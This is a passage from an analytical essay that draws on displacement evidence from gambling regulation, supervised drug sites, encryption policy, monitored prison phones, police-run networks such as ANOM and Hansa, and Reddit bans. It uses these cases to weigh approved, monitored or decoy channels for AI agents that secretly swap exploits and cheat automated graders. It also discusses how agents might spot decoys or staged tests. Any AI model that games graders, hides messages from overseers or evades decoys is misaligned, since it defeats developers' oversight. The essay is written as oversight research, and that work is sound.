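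In the Netherlands, how far licensed online gambling has replaced the unlicensed kind depends on whether one counts people or money. About 94% of online gamblers use licensed operators, but those operators received only about 49% of gambling revenue in early 2025, according to SBC News (2026). If each gambler used only one kind of operator, those on unlicensed sites would lose about 16 times as much on average as those on licensed ones.

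Dutch rules may have contributed to this split by limiting most adults' net deposits with licensed operators to €700 a month. InterGame's *KSA* reports that the regulator found players lost less after the limits came in and very large losses became much rarer. But the people the limits were meant to protect had the most reason to leave licensed operators. A developer who reports that 94% of agents use the approved channel could have the same problem if the other 6% are exchanging exploits.

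### Whether safer conditions encourage more of the activity

A common objection to harm reduction is that people take more risks when the consequences become less severe. Economists treat this effect, called *risk compensation*, as a form of moral hazard. R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work* gives the example of drivers with all-wheel drive, who often take more risks in bad weather than other drivers.

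Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, tested the objection on US laws that made naloxone easier to obtain. States passed these laws at different times, which let the researchers separate their effect from nationwide trends. They found that wider access led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no measurable net reduction in deaths. Their 2018 working paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, had reported a 14% increase in opioid-related deaths in the Midwest. The published version is more cautious and concludes that naloxone has an important role but may need complementary measures to reduce deaths.

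By contrast, *With a Little Help from My Friends* used US death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that naloxone access laws were associated with 9 to 11% fewer opioid-related deaths. The rise in emergency visits is also ambiguous, because a person who would have died at home may now survive and go to hospital. The thefts are harder to explain this way. The objection remains plausible, but the naloxone evidence does not establish how large the effect is.

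It may apply less to supervised sites. Naloxone makes drug use safer wherever someone carries it, but a site protects people only while they are there. So even if some people use drugs more often, the additional use may take place under supervision.

Developers face a similar choice when they decide how to treat agents that admit to cheating. Promising not to penalise anything an agent posts on the approved channel resembles a supervised site. Ending all penalties for cheating, so that agents have no reason to hide it, is closer to naloxone and could encourage cheating everywhere. Even the narrower promise might lead agents to explore more exploits, because they can discuss them safely, and then use those exploits elsewhere.

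### Why people moved, and why some did not

Price and supply seem to have mattered for cannabis. Business of Cannabis attributes the change in 2020 to ample supply, which lowered prices, and to more buying from licensed shops and websites during the pandemic. By contrast, the Dutch government raised its gambling tax from 30.5% to 37.8% in two steps. It had expected the increase to bring in about €216 million more a year from 2026, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). But SBC News (2025) reported that tax income for 2025 was likely to be lower than in 2024, and attributed the drop partly to heavy gamblers moving to unlicensed sites.

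Small inconveniences also kept some people from using the sites. When Insite was busy, some visitors picked up clean syringes and injected elsewhere instead of waiting. Garipy and colleagues note that Edmonton's central site, near public transport, had a clearer effect on deaths than a less central one in Calgary.

The approved option also has to provide what people want. Smoking is now the main way of taking drugs in Canada, but few supervised sites allow it. Some Swedish gamblers told the regulator that they used unlicensed sites for games that licensed operators do not offer. This may be why licensed operators have a larger share of sports betting than of online casino games. The Swedish government put those shares at 92–96% and 72–82%, according to Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden*.

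Trust and enforcement are harder to separate. Stigma keeps some drug users away from supervised sites, and a police presence could easily do the same. In Vancouver, however, the police supported Insite, the supervised injection site. DeBeck, Wood and colleagues (2008), in *Police and public health partnerships*, found that officers had referred 182 of 1,090 clients, or 16.7%, to the site at some point. Police who come across someone injecting in public can discourage it and direct the person to the approved site at the same time. Sweden plans a law that would let its regulator act against any unlicensed gambling website accessible in the country, even one not aimed at Swedes.

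### How far the comparison applies to agents

The comparison is closest for agents that use a hidden channel only because they have nothing better. They resemble people who inject in an alley because they have no room of their own, and a convenient approved channel might attract many of these agents. Agents looking for exploits are more like the Dutch gamblers who want to bet more than the legal limit, because no developer would knowingly supply exploits.

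Drug users and agents differ mainly in what drives their demand. Some drug users are dependent and will take the drug whether or not a site opens, so it is reasonable to expect a supervised injection to replace an unsupervised one. Agents have no such fixed need to exchange messages. Their demand depends on their tasks and training, and a channel can increase it, as OpenAI's message board did when agents stayed for group projects unrelated to their own tasks. The displacement rate for agents could therefore be far below the rate of 1 that seems plausible for Insite.

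A developer can repair an impossible task or change how it trains the next model, and much of the agents' demand for help may then disappear. Health officials largely lack this option, because no city can remove an addiction that quickly. Before opening a channel, a developer should therefore fix the tasks and check how much hidden communication remains, because only that remainder needs a substitute.

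A message board also has no limit on seats, unlike a supervised injection site, so agents would not leave because it was full. Its capacity would instead depend on the people and programs that read it. At Insite, someone is in the room to respond when a visitor stops breathing, but OpenAI's response targets are too slow to contain an exploit that spreads as fast as the one at Google DeepMind.

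## Encryption and lawful access: whether people use a channel they know is watched

Encryption policy experts have also long disputed whether people with something to hide will use a channel they know others can read. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message cannot read it or give the police a readable copy. *Lawful access* means the state can read messages under a warrant, usually because a company keeps a key or can obtain one.

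Critics of lawful access object mainly that criminals and hostile governments could use it too. Even if engineers could prevent that, lawful access would help the police only if the people they are after kept using services the police can read. Some people use an app for convenience, because it came with the phone or their friends use it, but others choose one because outsiders cannot read it, and they may leave if that changes. Those who want secrecy include journalists protecting their sources as well as criminals.

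### Whether offenders would switch

Opponents of lawful access argue that it catches careless offenders while determined ones switch to other encrypted products. They say a law can bind only some companies, and the alternatives are easy to find. Serious offenders have the most reason to look for them, which leaves the police reading everyone else's messages. *Separating the Fact from Fiction* (2019), a brief by US advocacy groups, makes this case against then US Attorney General William Barr's demand for access. It predicts that his targets would quickly move to new encrypted services.

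Police reply that most offenders use whatever service is most convenient. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew an access scheme existed. Reports of child sexual abuse material lend this some support. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 36 million reports in 2023, mostly from large platforms that openly scan for such images. But this figure counts reports rather than offenders, and it leaves out anyone who had already moved to a service that doesn't scan.

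Both sides could be right, since they are talking about different people. Lawful access might let the police read most offenders' messages but still miss those of the most dangerous offenders, some of whom have bought special encrypted phones. The police secretly ran or broke into a few of the networks these phones used.

### The Clipper chip and the supply of alternatives

The US government tried to create an approved form of encryption in 1993. Its Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), encrypted telephone calls but left the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call in a block of data that only the government could unlock. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves of the chip's key, unlock the block and decrypt the call.

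The receiving chip would not work unless the block of data that gave the government access passed a check based on a 16-bit number. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that this check was too weak. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a random fake block passes about once in 65,536 attempts, and a computer can keep trying until one does. A caller who wanted secrecy could therefore have stayed on the approved channel, used the government's strong encryption, and blocked the government's access.

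The flaw embarrassed the government, but Clipper also appealed to few buyers. Its use was voluntary, and people who wanted convenience had no reason to buy an encrypting telephone. Those who cared enough about secrecy to buy one were unlikely to want the government to hold a key. Few people outside government bought the phones, and the government had abandoned the chip by 1996. An approved channel for agents would fail in the same way if privacy were its main attraction, so it has to offer something else, such as answers from staff or reliable file sharing.

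*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 44% of the foreign products were free. Users could therefore switch to services beyond the reach of US law, a concern that Daskal, in *International Spillover Effects*, lists among the objections to an American mandate.

However, the survey counted products, not users, so it cannot show how many people would switch. If the police are right about defaults, most offenders would ignore the alternatives even if there were hundreds. For agents, alternatives are even easier to find. OpenAI's agents made message boards out of folder names and a neglected wiki, neither of which would have appeared in a survey of communication products.

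### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

Britain's dispute with Apple is a case of closing a secret option. By default, Apple's data centres hold the keys to the files that customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, so Apple can open them. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most of this data, including backups and photos, only on the customer's devices. Customers must first set up a recovery contact or a recovery key (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026), because Apple can no longer help them if they are locked out. Those who turn the setting on therefore accept some inconvenience for the sake of security or secrecy.

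In early 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data. Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection setting from new British customers that February. In August the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued another order, this time aimed at British users. A court then dismissed Apple's legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

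The government refused to confirm any of this until 19 November 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) rejected its claim that confirmation would harm national security. The judges have not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the government cannot use this power to regulate the security a company offers its customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

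As of 21 November, new customers in Britain still could not turn the setting on. Those who already had it on will have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had not set a deadline by then. Some people may therefore still be using the setting nearly two years after its withdrawal.

Someone who cannot use the setting can store files with another encrypted service or on a disk at home. There seem to be no public figures on how many British customers used it, or on where those who wanted it now keep their data. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a return rate or tell whether the police gained anything.

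### Scanned and unscanned messages in the EU

In the EU, scanned and unscanned services already exist side by side. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo voluntarily scan some communications for child sexual abuse material. A temporary law adopted in July 2026 allows this until April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Anyone who wants to avoid scanning can install one of these apps for free, and many people already have one because their friends do.

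In 2022, the European Commission proposed that scanning cover encrypted messages too. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) explains that by late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded these messages from the permanent law. The exclusion may not hold. A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the member states' side of the talks, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages in the voluntary scanning rules (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

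The German Bar Association warns that this could permit *client-side scanning*, in which software on the user's device checks a message before encrypting it. The European Parliament wants compulsory orders aimed at suspects instead of general voluntary scanning. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December.

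Client-side scanning would make people's choice of app matter much less, because messages are checked before they leave the phone. AI developers can already do something similar by monitoring agents' reasoning, which may show a plan to send a message even if the developers cannot read the channel that carries it. Developers who can do this have less need to draw agents to an approved channel, as long as the agents' reasoning reveals what they intend to do.

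### What people did after learning about surveillance

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that showed how much internet traffic the agency could collect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the news to test whether people read less about sensitive subjects when they learn that they may be watched.

Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the news of June 2013. The data ran from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney fitted separate trends to the months before and after the news, and found both a sudden drop in views and a change in the trend's direction. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month, then fell by more than a quarter within two months, to about 2.2 million. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

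Some of the fall may have had other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the Snowden stories, so readership might have declined anyway. The fighting in Gaza in November 2012 also drew many extra readers to the article on Hamas, which could have distorted the total. Penney repeated the analysis without that article and still found a drop.

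Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a similar pattern in Google searches in 11 countries. They had people rate how sensitive 282 search terms were. After June 2013, searches fell for terms the raters thought could get someone into trouble with the US government. Because the study compared terms, a general decline in searching is an unlikely explanation, but the study, like Penney's, cannot rule out changes in the news.

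Neither study followed individual people. Readers who stopped visiting the Wikipedia articles may have moved to a hidden channel, reading about the same subjects somewhere they considered safer, or they may have lost interest.

Most readers of these articles were doing nothing wrong, so surveillance seems to have discouraged harmless activity. If agents reacted the same way, a notice that staff read the approved channel might reduce honest requests for help. The human auditor in Ozer and Nti's experiment had no reliable effect on cheating, but harmless questions may be easier to deter because agents have less to gain from asking them.

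### Monitored phones in prison cells

Prisons are a closer parallel to an approved channel for agents, because many prisoners can choose between a phone that staff monitor and an illegal one. In England and Wales, the official phones connect only to numbers the prison has approved, and staff can record and listen to calls. These phones were traditionally on the landings, where prisoners had to queue and calls were limited to ten minutes. Some prisons then put phones in the cells, which made calling far more convenient because prisoners could call from early morning until late at night. The monitoring and the restriction to approved numbers stayed the same.

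Ellison, Coates and colleagues (2018), in *The demand for and use of illicit phones in prison*, studied early examples of in-cell phones in 2014. They interviewed 67 prisoners and 20 heads of security in 20 prisons. Where every cell had a phone, both prisoners and staff reported fewer illicit mobiles. Prisoners also said mobiles were cheaper there than in other prisons, which could mean fewer people wanted them. One prisoner guessed that 80 to 90% of those with a mobile would give it up for a phone in their cell.

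Staff and prisoners both said that drug dealers kept their mobiles. One head of security said, "They're not going to be doing that on the prison phones, are they?" Dealers need secrecy and usually need to call numbers that no prison would approve, so a more comfortable place to make monitored calls is of little use to them.

Some prisoners with no criminal purpose also kept their illicit mobiles, partly because official calls were expensive and relatives outside often paid for the mobile. Others disliked being overheard. One prisoner had avoided the official phones for years because he considered his family a private matter. He switched to them only near the end of his sentence, when he did not want to risk extending it, so the penalty for using the hidden channel mattered more to him than the quality of the watched one.

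It is hard to tell how much of the reported fall was due to the phones. Some prisons gave them only to prisoners with a record of good behaviour, who could lose them if they broke the rules. These prisoners may have been less likely to own a mobile in the first place, and they had more to lose if staff found one.

*Evaluation of digital technology in prisons* (Palmer, Hatcher and Tonkin, 2020) later examined seven public prisons with phones in cells. Prisoners spent more minutes on official calls in all six prisons with figures from before and after the phones arrived. Staff and prisoners again believed that the phones had reduced illicit mobile use, but the evaluation did not measure it. In the terms of the displacement rate, V rose, but the only evidence that H0 fell to H1 is the opinion of staff and prisoners.

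In the evaluators' survey, 40% of the prisoners who responded said the cost of calls mattered most in deciding how often they called, while 9% said privacy did. Only a third of prisoners returned the survey, though, and those running a business on a hidden phone may have been less willing to answer questions about calls.

Prisoners and staff told Palmer and colleagues that some prisoners used the monitored phones to organise crimes, or made threatening calls on them with someone else's PIN. So at least some people with something to hide will use a channel they know is monitored, if they think they can blame someone else or that nobody will listen. An approved channel for agents would likewise need a reliable way to identify senders. The extra calls on the prison phones also created more work for the staff who monitored them.

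French officials counted seized phones, but their figures conflict. In July 2016, the prison at Montmédy installed phones in cells and recorded the calls. A document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, gives a 10% fall in seizures. McCoin's *French Officials to Install Phones in 50,000 Prison Cells* reports that the authorities cited a 31% fall from the same period a year earlier. The two figures may cover different periods. Both come from one prison with no comparison group, and seizures depend on how hard staff search.

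Seizures may also understate the effect on people who only want to call home. Ellison and colleagues found that security staff concentrated on high-risk prisoners and mostly noticed the dealers' phones, because family callers hid theirs well. If every family caller gave up a phone that staff would never have found, seizures would not fall. Similarly, investigators who search for hidden agent messages by looking for stolen credentials would miss a fall in harmless traffic and might conclude that the approved channel had no effect.

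National figures do not show a decline in finds of illicit phones. Prison staff in England and Wales reported 7,451 finds of phones or SIM cards in 2013. The UK government's *Post-Implementation Review* of its power to disconnect prison mobiles gives 10,600 finds in the year to March 2018 and almost 12,000 in the year to March 2020. The prison service, HMPPS, recorded 12,166 in the year to March 2025, a 14% rise that implies about 10,700 the year before. More prisons had put phones in cells by then, but changes in searching, smuggling and recording could have offset any resulting reduction in finds. The official evidence is therefore too limited to show how much illicit use the in-cell phones replaced, although accounts from inside prisons agree on who was most likely to switch.

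### Which group agents resemble

Agents working together on a task that their developer wants done most resemble the prisoners who call home. Anthropic's agents in the Fermat project, for instance, had no apparent reason to hide their messages. Such agents should use the approved channel if it is easy to use and reaches the right agents. But like prisoners put off by the official phones, even honest agents would have a reason to use another channel if the approved one had long delays or strict limits on message length.

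OpenAI's agents on Artifactory are harder to place in either group, because they sought secrecy from the automated scorer but seldom from people. The same agent might have asked for a missing file on a board that staff read, but avoided posting a method of cheating where the scorer might see it. Prison dealers similarly called their families on the phones they used for business. It may therefore be more accurate to sort messages rather than agents into the two groups, and to expect a different displacement rate for each kind of message.

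Defaults may influence agents more than people because a developer can describe the approved channel in every agent's instructions, so each agent starts its run knowing where to find the others. People are rarely told so clearly where to go. But defaults may also be easier for agents to abandon, since an agent can post in a new place within seconds and leave directions for the rest, while a person who changes apps has to persuade friends to follow. Some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have called for encryption, which suggests that agents can at least ask for secrecy, whether or not they would act on it.

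The change from landlines to cell phones made a watched channel more convenient without making it more private. A developer could test the effect of a similar change on agents by shortening delays on an approved channel, keeping the monitoring the same, and seeing which hidden messages disappear. In a separate trial, the developer could keep the channel equally convenient and tell some agents that staff read it, others that the grader does, and others that both do. If agents moved messages about exploits to a hidden channel only when the grader was reading, separating the approved channel from grading would do more to make those messages visible than making the channel more convenient.

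## Honeypots and police-run networks: channels watched in secret

The prison dealers who kept their mobiles wouldn't discuss business on a phone that staff could hear. One way to observe people like them is to watch a channel without telling them. A honeypot is a decoy system or service set up to observe whoever uses it. Some are computers hidden among the real ones on a company's network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to them, so almost any connection is a sign of an intruder. Others are working services, such as a phone network or an illegal market, that people join to avoid the police.

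A police-run service works only while its users don't know that police are reading it, whereas an approved channel can work even if everyone knows that staff read it, as long as it is useful enough. The secrecy lets police collect messages that an openly watched channel is likely to miss. A developer could do the same by planting a message board for agents to find and reading it in secret. The agents would think the board was a hidden channel, and might post exploits there that they would keep off a board they knew staff were reading.

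### Decoys that attackers expect

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) tested whether decoys still work on attackers who have heard about them. It used data from the Tularosa study, in which professional security testers each spent a day trying to break into a simulated company network. Every network had 50 real computers, and about half of the testers also faced 50 decoys. The decoys responded to scans almost as real computers would, but any attempt to break into one failed. The researchers told about half of the testers, "There may be deception on the network", whether or not there was any.

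| Group | Testers | Successful exploits reported (average) | Alerts for one common exploit on real computers (average) | Minutes to first decoy contact | Testers who tried to log in to a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 | – | – |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 | – | – |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 20.6 | 22 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 11.7 | 11 |

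The decoys protected the real computers and exposed the attackers. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. Among the commands these testers typed that contained a computer's address, 52% contained the address of a decoy.

The warning did not help testers avoid the decoys. Warned testers touched a decoy sooner, apparently because they went looking for the deception, and they aimed a popular attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 on average, against 1.7). Only one tester correctly identified any decoys. That tester reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" and also mistook several real computers for fakes.

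But half as many testers tried to log in to a decoy after a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress, though it could also mean that the warned testers were more wary. The drop matters little for detecting intruders, because the first contact raises the alarm, but it matters more for learning what they are planning, since an intruder who looks around and leaves reveals little.

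Where there were no decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although some testers blamed their failures on nonexistent deception. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes an earlier phase of this research in which testers who knew about decoys avoided computers running Windows XP and concentrated on those running Windows 7. Both sets of computers included real machines as well as decoys, so the warning also kept testers away from some real computers.

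Other forms of deception can also stop attackers. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues built deception into the computers themselves and found that it prevented participants from completing a data-theft task.

However, the Tularosa testers' job was to attack this network, so they could not go elsewhere, and they risked nothing by being caught. The study shows that decoys can be hard to spot even for experts who expect them. It does not show whether people would abandon a service they suspected of being a trap, as criminals who bought encrypted phones could.

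### How ANOM gained users

Several companies have sold encrypted phones aimed at criminals. One of them, Phantom Secure, charged $1,500 to $2,000 for a phone with six months' service. Its phones could not make normal calls or browse the internet, and they could exchange messages only with each other. The FBI shut the company down in 2018, then recruited an informant who had distributed the phones and was developing a new brand, ANOM. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police built a master key into ANOM's encryption, and a server received a copy of each message.

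According to Cheviron's sworn statement for the FBI in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), ANOM started in October 2018 with about 50 phones, which three former Phantom Secure distributors supplied to criminals, mainly in Australia. Growth was slow at first because it depended on word of mouth, and a year later ANOM had several hundred users.

ANOM grew faster when the authorities closed its rivals. Demand for ANOM rose after European investigators announced in July 2020 that they had dismantled EncroChat. On 12 March 2021, US prosecutors announced charges against the head of Sky Global, the company behind the Sky ECC network, and the network shut down. ANOM had about 3,000 active users before the charges and nearly 9,000 by mid-May. Cheviron calls the increase a direct result of the charges.

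But most of Sky's users must have gone elsewhere or stopped. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, at least 70,000 Sky devices were in use. Even if all of the roughly 6,000 new ANOM users came from Sky, they would account for less than 9% of those devices. Although the authorities closed Sky while secretly running ANOM, they captured only a small share of the displaced users in the first two months. ANOM might have attracted more with time, since people could buy its phones only through trusted distributors.

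ANOM also carried only part of its users' conversations. Cheviron saw cases in which people arranged drug shipments on ANOM but used Sky or another brand, Ciphr, to plan how to hide the profits. They kept a second channel even though they did not know the police were reading the first. So if agents split their messages between an approved board and a hidden one, that alone would not prove they were avoiding the people who read the approved board.

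The messages ANOM did carry were unusually revealing. Agents had catalogued more than 27 million of them by the time the FBI closed the network in June 2021, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, in *FBI’s Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*. The investigation led to 800 arrests, and police acted on more than 150 threats to people's lives. Users would hardly have sent such messages over a network they knew the FBI ran.

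### Where criminals went after the FBI revealed its role

The FBI wanted criminals to lose trust in these phones. Randy Grossman, the acting US attorney, said the announcement was meant to "shatter any confidence" in the industry. Police gain if criminals conclude that no encrypted phone is safe, but a developer also needs agents to trust the channels on which they report problems.

The announcement seems to have frightened at least one competitor. Cox, a journalist at Motherboard, citing an industry source, reported that Ciphr banned its Australian resellers because its owner feared being next. Graeme Biggar, head of Britain's National Crime Agency, said in remarks reported by Computer Weekly that by March 2026 specialised networks still existed, but none on the scale of EncroChat or Sky ECC. He said criminals had largely moved to the same consumer apps as everyone else, and some had begun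 to meet in person more often.

The police operations may not be the only reason for this move. Biggar noted that consumer apps had become "pretty safe" over the same period, so criminals might have switched anyway to avoid paying for a special phone. Police now have a harder task where these apps use end-to-end encryption. But British police were still securing convictions with information from EncroChat, and the total had reached 2,437 by 2026.

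Some criminals kept using specialised networks. French and Dutch authorities intercepted more than 2.3 million messages on one called MATRIX, reading them for three months before closing it, according to Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals* (2024). People could join MATRIX only by invitation, and its founders believed it was more secure than earlier services. Secret monitoring thus worked again more than three years after the FBI publicised ANOM.

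But users had also become harder to follow. Eurojust says the market had split into smaller and custom-built tools after police closed several large services. After another network, Ghost, was closed, heise online's *International investigators take criminal communication platform Ghost offline* reported that criminals were spreading their activities over several tools to avoid relying on one. It is unclear how much of this happened because users learned that police had read their messages and how much because they lost the services. Two illegal markets closed in 2017 offer a better comparison, because police had secretly run only one of them.

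### The takeover of Hansa

The FBI took down AlphaBay, then the largest market on the dark web, in early July 2017 and at first kept quiet about it. Many users assumed the administrators had run off with their money. Dutch police had already secretly taken over Hansa, a much smaller market, and were waiting for AlphaBay's users to arrive. They ran it for 27 days and turned off encryption of personal messages, which let them read details such as street addresses. On 20 July they closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

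*A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) analysed what people wrote about the closures on two Reddit forums. Hansa was the most recommended replacement for AlphaBay, and so many people tried to join that it had to suspend registration. Users particularly liked a payment feature that they believed would protect them from theft by the administrators, but hardly anyone suspected the police.

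After the announcement, some users feared that the next popular market would also be a trap, and they struggled to agree on which one to recommend. Most still planned to carry on. Before the police role became known, nine of 132 comments on the subject (7%) came from people who intended to stop trading or take a break. Afterwards, about 15% of those who stated their plans intended to stop. These figures cover only people who chose to post, so they are weak evidence of what users did. Some users learned from the exposure how to hide better. Some of those who planned to continue said they would buy only from sellers they already trusted, and directly instead of through a market. Others urged future markets to drop automatic encryption, because relying on it had made users careless.

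van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, traced 220 sellers who joined the forum of a third market, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. They matched usernames and encryption keys, which sellers use to prove their identity, against records from other markets. About 50% had previously sold only on AlphaBay, 2% only on Hansa and 8% on both. (The text gives 40% for AlphaBay, but the paper's chart and its count of 131 known migrants imply 50%.) The other 40% had no traceable history.

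Van Wegberg and Verburgh suggest that many of the untraceable sellers came from Hansa and had abandoned their old identities because the police might know them. These sellers would have given up a lot, since buyers choose sellers largely by reputation. The timing supports this explanation, because after Hansa closed, the number of arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off while the number of untraceable sellers kept rising.

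Other explanations are possible. AlphaBay had over 40,000 sellers, so one would expect few arrivals from Hansa anyway. Some untraceable sellers may have been genuinely new, drawn in by the news coverage. Known Hansa sellers make up 10% of the 220, but the true share could be as high as 50% if all the untraceable sellers also came from Hansa. The study also leaves out sellers who quit or went to other markets, so it cannot give a return rate for Hansa.

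Sellers behaved very differently after police closed the drug market Archetyp in June 2025. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market* reports that they were back on forums within hours, showing proof of their old identities. This fits the view that sellers hide their old identities when they learn that police have been running a market, but keep them when police only close one. However, the two cases are eight years apart, and Archetyp had encouraged its sellers to carry such proof between markets.

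Mistrust has not ended the trade either. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) describes widespread mistrust on dark web markets, which now close before they attract many users. Yet a new market, BlackOps, opened in July 2025 with about 42,000 listings and had about 64,000 by the end of November. People who badly want something will apparently use a channel they don't fully trust if the alternatives are no better.

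### Whether agents would find out

Hansa's users could warn one another on Reddit. An agent usually can't warn later agents, because its run ends and the next agent starts without its memories. A developer might therefore be able to use the same decoy board on thousands of agents, as long as none of them leaves a note about it where later agents will look.

Agents could also learn about decoys from public reports, either in their training data or through web searches during a task. A report that explains how to recognise a particular decoy could make it useless, but the Tularosa results suggest that knowing only that decoys exist does not help much. Those results come from people, however, and a model that has read thousands of descriptions of tests may be better than a human expert at noticing that something is staged.

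Training could teach agents to avoid decoys even if they never read about them. Suppose 100 agents in training look for a message board. Eighty post on the decoy, while 20 notice something odd about it and communicate elsewhere. If the developer lowers the scores of the 80, training reinforces whatever the 20 did. If the developer leaves the scores alone, training may reward cheating, as it can with any readable board that stays open. A developer could avoid both problems by using decoys only in tests after training, as long as it didn't train the model on the results.

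The operator of a decoy also has to decide how much harm to allow on it. Reddit users called the Dutch police hypocritical for running a market that sold drugs. While the police were in charge, Hansa banned sales of fentanyl, a very potent opioid, and some users welcomed the ban as a way to attract less police attention. So an operator can sometimes block the most dangerous activity without revealing the decoy. A developer could try to disable a working exploit on a decoy board and make the failure look like an ordinary fault. But agents might adapt, as those on the German wiki did when they backed up pages that the moderator was deleting.

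### Whether deceiving agents makes them less cooperative

The main argument against decoys is that they could undermine the channels where agents are supposed to be honest. An agent that reports a faulty task has to believe that someone will read the report and that the developer won't penalise it for reporting. If it knows that the developer runs fake channels, it has a reason to doubt both. It might then treat an approved channel as another trap, just as the testers avoided real computers they suspected were decoys.

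One reply is that agents may not react to deception as people do. A new agent has no memory of being deceived and no reputation to rebuild, and its willingness to report problems may depend mostly on its training and instructions. Developers already test models in invented situations, and Gomez's escalation channel worked in one of them, the blackmail scenario. But the models may not have realised that the scenario was fictional, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would behave if they knew their developer deceived them.

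The objection applies more strongly to ANOM, whose distributors falsely told customers that it was secure, than to a decoy board that agents find on their own, which involves no such promise. A developer could announce that some unapproved places are decoys without saying which, and always tell the truth about who reads the approved channel. If agents resemble the Tularosa testers, the announcement would barely reduce the number that touch a decoy, though those agents might reveal less there. Naming the approved channel in every agent's instructions would make agents less likely to mistake it for a decoy.

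An experiment could test whether agents react differently to decoy boards than to lies about an approved channel. The developer would tell one group that it runs decoy boards, tell a second that it once lied about who could read an approved channel, and tell a third nothing. All three would then get the same faulty tasks and the same reporting tool. If only the second group filed fewer reports than the third, developers could use decoys without losing much cooperation, but would have to avoid lying about the approved channel. If the first group also filed fewer, even openly announced decoys would reduce reporting, and developers would have to weigh the lost reports against the hidden activity the decoys revealed.

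## Where users go when a platform is closed to them

A developer that finds a hidden channel can keep reading it in secret, as the Dutch police did with Hansa, or close it. The effect of closing it depends on the return rate, which is the share of the lost activity that reappears elsewhere. The best data come from social media, where platforms have closed many large communities whose members often left public records of where they posted next.

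### Reddit's bans of 2015

Reddit consists of forums, called subreddits, that users create and run. In the summer of 2015 it banned several under a new policy against harassment. The largest was r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers. Another was r/CoonTown, a smaller forum for racist content.

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, followed 22,211 regular posters from r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 from r/CoonTown. They matched each with a similar user from forums that Reddit had left open. After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. The gap was smaller for r/CoonTown, at 19% against 16%. Those who stayed posted about as much as their matches did, but their use of hateful words fell relative to the matched users, by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and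 81% for r/CoonTown. Hateful words did not increase significantly in the forums they moved into.

Some of that fall is automatic, because closing a forum removes whatever people would have written in it. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier study included the banned forums in its counts. They examined a later round of bans in June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums, and counted only comments made elsewhere on the site. Slurs by the affected users fell by about 20% in those comments. People's behaviour seems to improve after a ban, but probably by much less than the 2015 figures suggest.

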